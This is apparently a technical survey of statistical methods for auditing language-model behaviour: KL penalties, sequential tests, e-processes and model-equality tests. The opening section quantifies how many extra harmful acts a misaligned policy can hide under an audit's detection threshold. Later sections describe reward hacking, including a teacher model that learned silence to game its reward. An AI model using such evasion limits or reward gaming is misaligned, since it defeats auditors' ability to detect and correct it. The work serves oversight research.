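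### Harm spread over many interactions

When the safe policy itself fails now and then, an unsafe policy can hide extra failures among the ordinary ones. Suppose it raises the rate from p0 to p0 + δ. For small δ the divergence per sample is, as before, about δ²/(2p0(1 − p0)), and it is never more than twice that, by an inequality in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). Tests become reliable only after the divergence over the whole audit has grown well past 1 nat. Setting n times the divergence equal to 1 and solving for the number of extra harmful acts, nδ, gives

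nδ = √(2p0(1 − p0)n) ≈ √(2p0n).

With p0 = 1% and n = 10,000, this is about 14 acts beyond the safe policy's expected 100. The safe policy's count has a standard deviation of about 10, so the best test still has α + β of about 0.48. Both error rates fall to 5% only when the misaligned policy adds about 35 acts, for the 1.35% rate found earlier.

The number of excess acts that can stay hidden grows with the square root of the audit's length. Over a million interactions it is about 141, ten times as many as before, but that is only 1.4% of the ordinary failures, down from 14%. A long enough audit will therefore detect any fixed excess rate, so a policy can stay hidden only by lowering its rate as the audit gets longer.

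The same pattern appears in covert communication, where a sender tries to transmit without an observer noticing the transmission. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states the square-root law, that a sender can hide on the order of √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel while the observer's α + β stays close to 1. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) proves the law for a broad class of channels and notes that a sender cannot simply repeat a covert message, because each repetition makes detection more likely.

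Auditors can detect a misaligned policy more reliably by pooling their records. If ten auditors each collect 10,000 samples from a policy that adds 14 harmful acts to every audit, each auditor alone has an α + β of about 0.48. Their pooled records contain 140 extra acts against a standard deviation of about 31, which lowers α + β to about 0.025.

Ordinary failures hide the unsafe policy's acts, as noise hides the covert sender's signal. Without these failures, the policy's chance of escaping a perfect judge falls to 10% when it commits an average of about 2.3 unsafe acts per audit, however long the audit runs.

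### KL penalties as a safety argument

Many developers already limit KL divergence during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learned from people's judgments scores a language model's outputs, and training adjusts the language model to raise those scores. The usual objective is the average reward minus w · D(P1‖P0), where P0 is the reference model, usually the one training starts from, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model is safe, this penalty seems to provide the limit on divergence that an auditor would want.

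The penalty treats harmful and useful changes alike. In the policy that maximizes this objective, each output's probability is proportional to P0(y | x) · exp(r/w), where r is its reward (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). Suppose w is 0.1 and the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 1 to a harmful act and 0 to everything else. The odds of the act rise by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, so an act that had a one-in-a-million probability now has a 2.2% probability. The new policy's KL divergence from P0 is 0.19 nats.

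Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what the penalty guarantees when an automated check gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. In an idealized version of training that starts from the reference model, the divergence cannot exceed (1 − a)/w, where a is the share of answers that pass the check at the start. They use Pinsker's inequality to limit the change in the probability of wrong answers that pass. With a = 50% and w = 0.1, the divergence can reach 5 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to rule out any change in probability, and the exact formula allows the probability of a one-in-a-million act to rise to 41%. They stress that the penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction.

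The penalty can also preserve bad behavior. Under the formula above, anything the reference model sometimes does keeps a positive probability. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes from this that pushing bad outputs below their rate in the optimal policy must reduce the penalized reward.

Training in practice departs from the formula in ways that weaken it as a safety argument:

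- Some developers restart the penalty from the newly trained model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such stages have the same optimum as one stage with a penalty k times weaker. In the example above, a second stage would take the harmful act from 2.2% to 99.8%. The paper's own experiments were kinder to the method, with higher true reward after resets than after a single stage.
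- Developers estimate the divergence from sampled outputs and often clip extreme likelihood ratios to keep training stable, according to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). A rare harmful act contributes to the divergence through just those extreme ratios.
- Some recent large training runs use no KL penalty at all. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two of them and calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it.

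The reference model may be a poor stand-in for safe behavior. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model trained to imitate trusted people. They say the KL penalty gives one firm guarantee, which is that the trained policy will never do anything the reference model gives zero probability. But an imitator can give some probability to acts the people would never commit, and the trained policy can then commit them too. The policy's KL divergence from the people is then infinite, even though its divergence from the imitator is small.

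They also prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator offers little protection in new situations. The imitator cannot rule out that the people it imitates would respond to an unprecedented event in some simple way. A trained policy can therefore adopt a simple strategy, and its KL divergence from the imitator will depend mainly on the length of the program describing that strategy and will not grow with how long the policy follows it.

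Their experiment shows a mild version of this. The language model Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, which scored as neutral. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies, after which further silence was predictable. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

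Longer conversations with the same total budget had less divergence per token, but the empty replies did not become less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count total divergence rather than divergence per token.

### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

A KL penalty is weakest when a few outputs can receive enormous rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential. They construct a policy that gets a reward above t with probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward rises by roughly c or more, however large t is. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/q], where q is the reference model's probability of exceeding t. With heavy tails, this divergence shrinks to zero as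 t grows.

For example, let q = 1/t³, c = 1 and t = 10,000. The policy then produces an extreme output about once in 10,000 samples, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.0017 nats. An auditor needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an extreme output. If the extreme reward is an error of the reward model, the policy scores much better than the reference model but is no more useful.

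Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model has light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward, and the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences that would fool one of the models. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026. It would also have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, because the reference model gave that exact text a probability of about exp(−1340). A KL penalty is thus a strong defense against one bizarre string, but a weaker one against behavior that many ordinary texts can express.

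Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and had a stronger reward model evaluate the results. Under a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. The same happened with unaltered scores when they trained a policy to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model scored highly. These are small models under deliberately adverse conditions, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it occurs in commercial training.

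Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence prevented the collapse in both experiments. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio P1/P0 on data from P1, so large ratios increase it much more than they increase KL divergence, which averages their logarithms. If the Rényi divergence is limited to 0.01 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million act can rise to only 0.010%, compared with 0.16% under a KL limit of the same size. This reduces the potential harm but makes the act harder to detect, since an auditor needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of catching an act that occurs 0.010% of the time.

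### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling raises reward without any training by drawing N answers from the reference model and returning the one with the highest reward. Researchers had long reported that its KL divergence from the reference model is ln N − (N − 1)/N per response. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper limit. For example, if the reference model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without bound as N increases.

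The method is much safer than its KL divergence suggests. It can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the N draws was harmful, so a harmful act becomes at most N times as likely, even if the reward model always prefers it. An arbitrary policy with the same divergence could do far worse:

| N | KL divergence, at most | One-in-a-million act under best-of-N, at most | Same act under any policy with that divergence, at most |
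|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 2 in a million | 2.1% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 16 in a million | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 0.1% | 48% |

The top row has the same divergence as the earlier RLHF example, where the penalty allowed the probability of a harmful act to rise from one in a million to about 2%. An auditor who knows that a vendor only added best-of-16 sampling to a certified model therefore has a much stronger guarantee than one who knows only that the divergence is below 1.84 nats. Confirming the guarantee by counting harmful acts would take many samples, because at a rate of 16 in a million, an auditor needs about 187,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

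## Testing one sample at a time

An audit of fixed length often continues after the answer is clear. Suppose an auditor has planned 1,570 samples to tell a 1% harm rate from a 2% one, and ten of the first 200 outputs are harmful. Those 200 outputs are about 150 times as probable at a 2% rate as at a 1% rate, so the remaining 1,370 samples will rarely change the verdict. A sequential test lets the auditor examine the evidence after every sample and stop once it is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the theory in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing.

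### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) applies when the auditor knows both policies. It uses the same likelihood ratio Λ as the Neyman–Pearson test, but with two thresholds instead of one:

1. Start with ln Λ = 0.
2. After each sample, add ln[P1(x, y)/P0(x, y)].
3. Flag the policy if ln Λ reaches an upper boundary ln A, pass it if ln Λ falls to a lower boundary ln B, and otherwise draw another sample.

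Wald set the boundaries at

A = (1 − β)/α  and  B = β/(1 − α).

Every record that ends in a flag is at least A times as probable under P1 as under P0. Adding up the probabilities of these records gives 1 − β ≥ A · α, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument for records that end in a pass gives the corresponding limit on the lower boundary.

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19, or +2.944 and −2.944 in natural logarithms. In the 1% against 2% example, each harmful output adds 0.693 to ln Λ and each harmless one subtracts 0.0102. A policy with no harmful outputs therefore passes after 291 samples, and each harmful output delays the pass by about 69 samples.

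The average length of the audit follows from an identity that Wald proved: the average of ln Λ at the stopping point equals the average number of samples times the average change per sample. If the test stops exactly on a boundary, this gives

average n if safe = [(1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) − α ln((1 − β)/α)] / D(P0‖P1),

average n if unsafe = [(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) − β ln((1 − α)/β)] / D(P1‖P0).

Both numerators are 2.65 in the example, so the audit takes about 850 samples on average if the policy is safe and 680 if it is unsafe. The saving is larger for stricter audits:

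| Both error rates | Fixed length (normal approximation) | SPRT average, safe policy | SPRT average, unsafe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,550 | 850 | 680 |
| 0.1% | 5,480 | 2,210 | 1,760 |

A single audit can take many more samples than these averages. With 5% errors, roughly one in eight audits of a safe policy takes more than 1,570 samples. The slowest case on average is a policy that matches neither hypothesis. At a harm rate of 1.44%, ln Λ has no tendency to rise or fall, and the audit takes about 1,230 samples on average.

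Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than the SPRT's needs at least as many samples on average, both when the policy is safe and when it is unsafe (as stated in Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). An auditor therefore doesn't have to accept longer audits of safe policies to get shorter audits of unsafe ones, or the reverse.

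The data-processing inequality gives a similar limit with a shorter derivation. The numerators above are kl(α‖1 − β) and kl(1 − β‖α), the KL divergences between the verdicts under the two policies. These divergences cannot exceed the divergence between the samples, which is the average number of samples times the divergence per sample. Any audit with both error rates at 5% therefore needs at least 850 samples on average for a safe policy and 680 for an unsafe one.

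The SPRT does not quite reach these minimums, because Λ usually jumps past the upper boundary. In the example, the last harmful output doubles Λ, so it can end anywhere between 19 and 38. This overshoot lowers the false alarm rate to about 4.0%, leaves the miss rate just above 5% and raises the average lengths to about 870 and 735. Wald showed that the sum of the two error rates never exceeds α + β, but one of them can exceed its own target. Fischer and Ramdas point out that widely used software applies these boundaries anyway.

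Boundaries of 1/α and β guarantee both error rates. In the example they are 20 and 1/20, and using them lengthens the audit by only about 2%. Fischer and Ramdas also recover some of the samples lost to overshoot. They reduce the last factor so that Λ equals exactly 1/α, which changes no verdict but makes the factors average less than 1 under the safe policy. They can therefore multiply every factor by a number slightly above 1, so the test can reach the boundary sooner and never reaches it later.

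### A clean record saves nothing

The number of samples saved on safe policies depends on how evidence of their safety accumulates. Suppose the safe policy never produces harmful outputs, the unsafe policy produces them at a rate of 0.001, and the judge makes no mistakes, so a single harmful output again proves the policy unsafe. Each harmless output multiplies Λ by 0.999, and the auditor can pass the policy with a 5% miss rate once Λ has fallen to 0.05, which takes 2,995 samples.

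The audit of an unsafe policy ends after about 950 samples on average, whether the policy is caught or passes. A safe policy always needs the full 2,995, as many as in a fixed-length audit. In the 1% against 2% example, a safe policy could pass early by producing fewer harmful outputs than expected. Here the auditor already expects a safe policy to produce none, so it cannot pass early.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, reach the same number with a different method. They test whether training a judge model on transcripts of AI debates has made it worse at related tasks. Their auditor asks the old and new versions the same question in many paraphrases. After t paraphrases without a decline, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at least 0.05^(1/t) of all such paraphrases would show no decline. This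 proportion is 97.0% after 100 paraphrases and 99.9% after 2,995. The auditor can stop at any point, but reaching 99.9% takes as many paraphrases as it would in an audit with the sample size fixed in advance.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening language-model evaluations, also notes that the savings from sequential testing depend on how difficult the case is. It adds that early stopping is reliable only under a valid sequential rule, which the p-value, the most familiar statistic, does not provide.

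### Why repeated looks break a fixed test

A p-value is the probability that a safe policy would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A fixed-length test with α = 5% flags the policy when the p-value at the planned sample size is 5% or less. This limits the chance of flagging a safe policy to 5%, but only if the auditor tests once. An auditor who recomputes the p-value after every sample and stops as soon as it drops below 5% has many chances to flag a safe policy by mistake.

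For normally distributed data, checking a two-sided 5% test at ten equally spaced points raises the false alarm rate to about 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a false alarm becomes certain with unlimited checks. The number of harmful outputs drifts around its expected value and eventually exceeds that value by more than any fixed number of standard deviations. Confidence intervals designed for a fixed sample size fail in the same way, according to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026).

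An auditor who finishes 1,570 samples with a p-value of 7% and then collects 500 more "to be sure" may not mean to peek, but has taken a second look. In clinical trials, researchers handle this by fixing the number of looks in advance and requiring very strong evidence at the early ones. An auditor who does the same has to keep to the schedule.

Richter and colleagues tested repeated peeking by comparing the toxicity of two sets of outputs from the same language model, so any difference the test detected was a false alarm. They ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 samples, up to 4,000. For two of the three models, 8.3% of runs (two of 24) raised a false alarm, and for the third none did. A valid 5% test would raise two or more false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time, so the case against peeking rests on the mathematics rather than this experiment.

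### Betting against the safe policy

An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. The likelihood ratio Λ is the simplest example. When testing a rate of 1% against 2%, a sample from the safe policy multiplies Λ by 2 with probability 0.01 and by 98/99 with probability 0.99, so the average factor is 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.

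Ville's inequality, after the mathematician Jean Ville, turns this property into a test:

P0(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the auditor stops when the e-process first reaches 1/α. The expected value of the e-process at stopping is at least 1/α times the probability that it ever reaches 1/α. That expected value cannot exceed 1, so the probability is at most α, regardless of how often the auditor checks.

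The e-process can be read as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the safe policy at fair odds. If the policy is safe, no betting system makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that it is not. Here is an invented run of the example, with α = 5% and a target of $20:

| Samples so far | Harmful outputs so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | $1.48 |
| 200 | 3 | $1.08 |
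| 300 | 7 | $6.54 |
| 400 | 9 | $9.67 |
| 500 | 11 | $14.30 |
| 589 | 12 | $11.70 |
| 590 | 13 | $23.40 |

The auditor flags the policy at sample 590. The auditor could also have validly stopped at sample 500, reported that a safe policy has at most a 7% chance of ever reaching $14.30, and resumed the audit a month later from the same wealth. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that this works because measures of this kind from different times remain valid when multiplied, which is not true of p-values.

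This gambler never passes a policy, because the test has no lower boundary. If the policy is unsafe, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by an average of D(P1‖P0) per sample, so the gambler eventually flags it. The wealth reaches $20 after about 765 samples on average, ignoring overshoot. Stein's approximation gave the same number of samples for a 5% false alarm rate. That number was too low for a fixed-length audit, but it is correct as the average length of a sequential one.

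An auditor who also wants to be able to pass a policy can place a second bet, against the hypothesis that the policy is unsafe. The wealth of this bet is 1/Λ. Stopping when either bet reaches its target gives the SPRT, with boundaries 1/α and β on Λ. Zhou and colleagues pair two opposed bets this way in audits where the auditor also chooses the inputs. They don't have to correct for running two tests, because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true.

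A valid test can still fail to detect an unsafe policy. An auditor who stakes nothing keeps $1 forever, and one who bets on the wrong harm rate can lose money even when the policy is unsafe. For example, if the auditor bets on a harm rate of 2% and the true rate is 1.3%, wealth tends to shrink even though the policy is worse than the safe one. One remedy is to estimate the harm rate from earlier samples before each bet. The bet remains fair because the estimate doesn't use the sample being bet on. Zhou and colleagues found that tests with estimated rates generally detected more failures than tests with fixed ones.

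### Behavioral Shift Auditing

Richter and colleagues apply this idea to the earlier case of the regulator checking a certified model. The regulator has no likelihoods and no description of the changed model, so a small neural network learns how to bet.

For each prompt x, the certified model and the current model each write an answer, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. The network φ converts each score into a stake between −½ and ½. The sample then multiplies the auditor's wealth by the betting score

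S = [1 + φ(certified model's score) − φ(current model's score)] / exp(ε).

If ε is zero and φ is 0.10 for the certified model's score and −0.05 for the current model's, wealth rises by 15%. After each batch, the auditor trains the network on all the scores so far to make wealth grow as fast as possible, then uses it to bet on the next batch. The auditor flags a change when wealth reaches 1/α.

Here ε is the amount of change the regulator tolerates, not the trigger mass. Richter and colleagues measure change by the neural net distance, the largest average difference in stakes that any allowed network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so wealth is an e-process. The tolerance slows detection of larger changes. At ε = 0.0038, it divides wealth by about 45 over 1,000 samples.

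The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral). Fine-tuning on 50,000 unsafe answers removed their safety training, and ten checkpoints of each model were saved along the way. With ε = 0, α = 5% and up to 2,000 samples per run, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. The more corrupted checkpoints took fewer samples to detect. In comparisons of each original model with itself, using up to 4,000 samples, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

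A second experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 on unrelated tasks such as translation and mathematics. All five resulting models became more toxic on average. The most toxic, trained partly on turning code into text and on detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With ε = 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, the test flagged all five models in every run of up to 4,000 samples. The detection rate fell as ε approached each model's estimated distance from the original.

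Choosing the tolerance, ε, is the difficult part. In the translation experiments, ε was the change produced by adding examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a model specialized in multilingual tasks in nearly all runs after 100 samples. With larger versions of both models, the added examples improved Llama 3 almost to the level of the specialized model, so ε rose from 0.0072 to 0.0604. The test did not distinguish the larger models in any of ten runs of up to 600 samples.

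The unit of ε also depends on how much data the network trains on. For the more corrupted checkpoints, the estimated neural net distance kept rising until the network had trained on the whole prompt collection. A tolerance of 0.0038 is therefore meaningful only for a particular network and sample size, and a regulator could not write it into a rule without specifying both.

These experiments concern diffuse changes. Richter and colleagues say that the test is not designed for backdoors.

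### Many behaviors or groups at once

Audits usually cover more than one behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which deliberately induced behavioral drift was concentrated in a few dimensions, so a single overall score would have missed it. Testing each behavior separately avoids this, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm.

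The usual way to limit false alarms across k tests is a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by k. In betting terms, the auditor tracks wealth separately for each of k data streams and flags the policy when the wealth in any stream reaches k/α. With 20 groups of users and α = 5%, the target rises from $20 to $400. If one group has a 2% harm rate instead of 1%, detecting the difference takes about 1,530 samples from that group, twice as many as testing that group alone would take.

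Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare this rule with three ways of merging the evidence. They derive upper bounds on the average stopping time, which depend on k and α as follows when k is large and α small:

| Rule | Flags (20 groups, α = 5%) when | One group deviates | All groups deviate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | one wealth reaches $400 | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
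| Average | the wealths total $400 | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | the wealths multiply to 20 | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | the mean of average and product reaches 20 | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

An auditor who uses Bonferroni with e-processes can switch to the average rule without ever needing more samples, because the total wealth is at least as large as the largest individual wealth.

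The product rule is riskier. If all 20 groups have a 2% harm rate, the rule needs only about 40 samples from each. If only one group has that rate, the other 19 wealths shrink and reduce the product. With fixed bets on a 2% rate, the product tends to grow only when at least nine of the 20 groups deviate. The balanced rule protects against a wrong guess about how many groups deviate, and the extra wait lasts at most until the better of the two wealths has doubled.

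Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams with α = 1%. When 1% of the streams deviated, the product rule had not flagged a deviation after 1,000 steps, while the balanced rule took about as long as Bonferroni and the average. When 30% deviated, all four rules took around 140 to 200 steps. When 75% deviated, the product and balanced rules finished within about 50 steps, ahead of the other two. In a test of a medical image model on ten types of scan, the product and balanced rules were likewise fastest when the model was biased on most types, and Bonferroni and the average were fastest after the researchers had corrected the bias on all but one type.

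The formulas are useful for comparing rules but not for planning an audit. With the constants from the proof, the Bonferroni bound for the simulated streams is about 285,000 steps, more than a thousand times the number the simulations needed. Each step also draws one sample from every stream, so 50 steps with 250 streams require 12,500 samples.

An auditor could use fewer outputs by scoring each one for 250 behaviors, but the streams would then depend on each other, and the product rule would no longer be valid. Suppose two streams are identical and each turns $1 into $1.50 or $0.50 with equal probability. Each bet is fair, but the product is 2.25 or 0.25, which averages 1.25 instead of 1. Averaging the streams' results remains valid however the streams are related. For ε = 0, Richter and colleagues instead give one network all the scores and let it place a single bet. For separate tolerances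 on separate behaviors, they use a Bonferroni correction.

An auditor who wants to certify every group, rather than raise an alarm about any one of them, doesn't need to correct for the number of groups. Wang and colleagues use several programs to generate paraphrases, compute a 95% lower bound for each program and report the smallest. That minimum can be too high only if the bound for the worst program is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time however many programs there are. Certifying ten groups at 99.9% still takes about 30,000 clean samples, because each group needs its own 2,995.

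## Testing when the unsafe policy is not specified

The likelihood ratio test and the SPRT both require the auditor to specify the unsafe policy. An auditor who cannot do this can only test whether the audited policy differs in any way from the safe policy P0. Distribution testing, a field of statistics and theoretical computer science, studies how many samples this takes.

### Identity and closeness testing

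Suppose a policy has k possible outputs. In identity testing, the auditor knows the probability that P0 assigns to each. The test must pass a policy with exactly these probabilities and flag any policy whose total variation distance from P0 is at least τ. For policies in between, either verdict is acceptable. In closeness testing, the auditor has only samples from P0, for example when a regulator has kept answers from the certified model but not the model itself.

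Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give the number of samples for each problem, up to constant factors:

- identity testing: √k / τ²
- closeness testing: the larger of k^(2/3) / τ^(4/3) and √k / τ²

(They use a distance twice as large as total variation, which affects only the constants.)

For a million possible outputs and τ = 0.1, identity testing takes about 100,000 samples, so the auditor can decide without seeing most of the outputs. Estimating the whole distribution to the same accuracy would take about k/τ², or 100 million. Closeness testing takes about 215,000 samples. It needs more than identity testing only when k exceeds 1/τ⁴, which is 10,000 here. The auditor uses the extra samples to learn which outputs are common under P0, because a repeated output is evidence of a difference only if P0 rarely produces it.

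### Waiting for coincidences

Liam Paninski proved the √k/τ² lower bound in 2008. The standard argument uses a family of policies that are hard to tell from the safe one. Suppose the safe policy gives each of k outputs probability 1/k. The outputs are divided into pairs, and a coin flip for each pair decides which output's probability rises to (1 + 2τ)/k and which falls to (1 − 2τ)/k. The altered policy is at distance τ from the safe one, but the auditor doesn't know how the coins landed.

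A single output then provides no evidence, because its probability, averaged over the coin flips, is still 1/k. Evidence requires two samples from the same set of twins. Two such samples are the same output with probability ½ under the safe policy and ½ + 2τ² under the altered one.

Such coincidences follow the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, n samples form about n²/2 pairs, of which about n²/k fall on the same twins, so the first coincidence takes about √k samples.

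With a million outputs and τ = 0.1, the auditor must distinguish a 52% match rate from a 50% one. By the normal approximation used earlier, 5% error rates require about 6,760 coincidences, which take about 82,000 samples to collect. An auditor who knew how the coins had landed could use the likelihood ratio test, which would need only about 265 samples. The extra samples are needed because the auditor doesn't know what the altered policy looks like.

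### Text has too many possible outputs

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are k = 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token strings. Identity testing at τ = 0.1 would take about 3 × 10²⁵ samples. Collecting them at a million a second would take about a trillion years, and would test only ten-token answers to a single prompt.

This is a worst-case figure, and real language is more predictable. A language model gives most of the 10⁴⁷ strings almost no probability. Canonne and colleagues also state a rate that depends on the reference policy itself. It replaces √k with

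(Σ P0(y)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where the sum leaves out the rarest outputs, up to a total probability of about τ. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, ten tokens would give 1,024 outputs and the test would take about 3,200 samples. An answer of 100 such tokens would still take about 10¹⁷. Predictability makes very short answers testable, but it does not rescue the general test for answers of ordinary length.

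### The price of tolerance

Identity testing also gives no guarantee for policies that are close but not identical to the reference, a weakness that more samples make worse. An auditor will meet many such policies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines its null hypothesis as unchanged model parameters, and lists fine-tuning, quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision), new system prompts and further reinforcement learning among the changes that deployed models undergo. A benign update changes the policy too, so a correct verdict of "different" does not show that the policy is misaligned. Canonne and colleagues note that statisticians have long made a similar complaint about null hypotheses of exact equality.

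A tolerant test deals with this by using two distances. It must pass any policy within τ₁ of the reference and flag any policy at least τ₂ away. Canonne and colleagues show that tolerant identity testing takes at least

√k/τ₂² + (k/log k) · max{ τ₁/τ₂², (τ₁/τ₂²)² }

samples, up to constants, and at most the same expression without the log k. A little tolerance is free. For a million outputs and τ₂ = 0.1, the auditor can accept distances up to about 0.001 at no real extra cost. If τ₁ is half of τ₂, however, the number of samples becomes nearly proportional to k itself. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the requirements grow and not exact sample sizes.

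| Possible outputs k | Identity, τ = 0.1 | Closeness, τ = 0.1 | Tolerant identity, τ₁ = 0.05 and τ₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 7.2 million |
| 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10³² | 9 × 10⁴⁶ |

Tolerating harmless changes takes many samples because an auditor can use matches between samples to detect that two policies differ, but not to measure by how much. Suppose a safe policy has a million equally likely outputs, and a harmless update makes it give one standard refusal 5% of the time. The updated policy is at distance 0.05 from the original, and the chance that two samples match rises about 2,500-fold. The altered policy with the twins is twice as far from the safe one, but its chance of a match rises by only 4%. An auditor who counted matches would therefore pass the wrong policy. To tolerate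 the first change and flag the second, the auditor has to come close to learning the probabilities of individual outputs.

Auditors can avoid these sample requirements by compressing each output into a few scores, querying the policy one token at a time, or reading the token probabilities directly.

### Comparing scores instead of texts

If a program sorts answers into ten bands of toxicity, k falls from 10⁴⁷ to 10, and identity testing at τ = 0.1 takes about 320 samples. Tolerant testing also becomes possible with few samples, and the auditor can base the tolerance on a quantity that matters, such as the share of answers in the worst band. The sequential behavior-score tests described earlier rely on the same compression.

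Scoring can hide a difference between policies. A policy that writes subtly insecure code, for instance, may have the same toxicity scores as the safe one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) reports a pair of models that an accuracy score could not separate. Both solved fewer than 10% of the problems in a set of programming tasks, though one wrote plausible but incorrect code and the other produced strings of nonsense.

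A general-purpose score lets an auditor test for changes without choosing a behavior in advance, but it may miss small changes or respond to irrelevant ones. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four language models from those of their quantized versions. With 10,000 training samples per version, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. An earlier study had used the same kind of classifier to distinguish unrelated models with about 98% accuracy.

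In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar sampled answers to a prompt and to an altered version of it, then compared similarity scores within the first set with scores between the two sets. Some alterations were relevant, meaning that they should have affected the answers, and the rest were irrelevant. When the test was set to flag 5% of the irrelevant alterations, it flagged between 2% and 23% of the relevant ones, depending on the model. Rauba and colleagues treat these rates as a measure of how sensibly each model responds to changes. For an auditor, the rates also mean that a shift in similarity was weak evidence that anything important had changed.

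### The model equality test

Gao and colleagues designed a closeness test for customers who want to know whether a company serves the model it advertises. Their test compares answers position by position instead of treating each whole answer as a separate outcome. The customer sends the same prompts to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, then proceeds as follows:

1. For two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
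2. Average this count over pairs of answers from the trusted copy, over pairs from the service, and over mixed pairs.
3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the average features of two distributions. The estimate has an expected value of zero if the two policies are the same. Gao and colleagues repeatedly draw both sets of answers from the trusted copy to see how large an estimate chance alone produces. They flag the service if its estimate exceeds 95% of those from the trusted copy.

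In simulations with five open models, they used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia articles and answers of up to 50 tokens. The altered versions were quantized or carried a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies the source of a text. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. (Power is the probability of flagging a real difference, or 1 − β.)

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Some deviations were large. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

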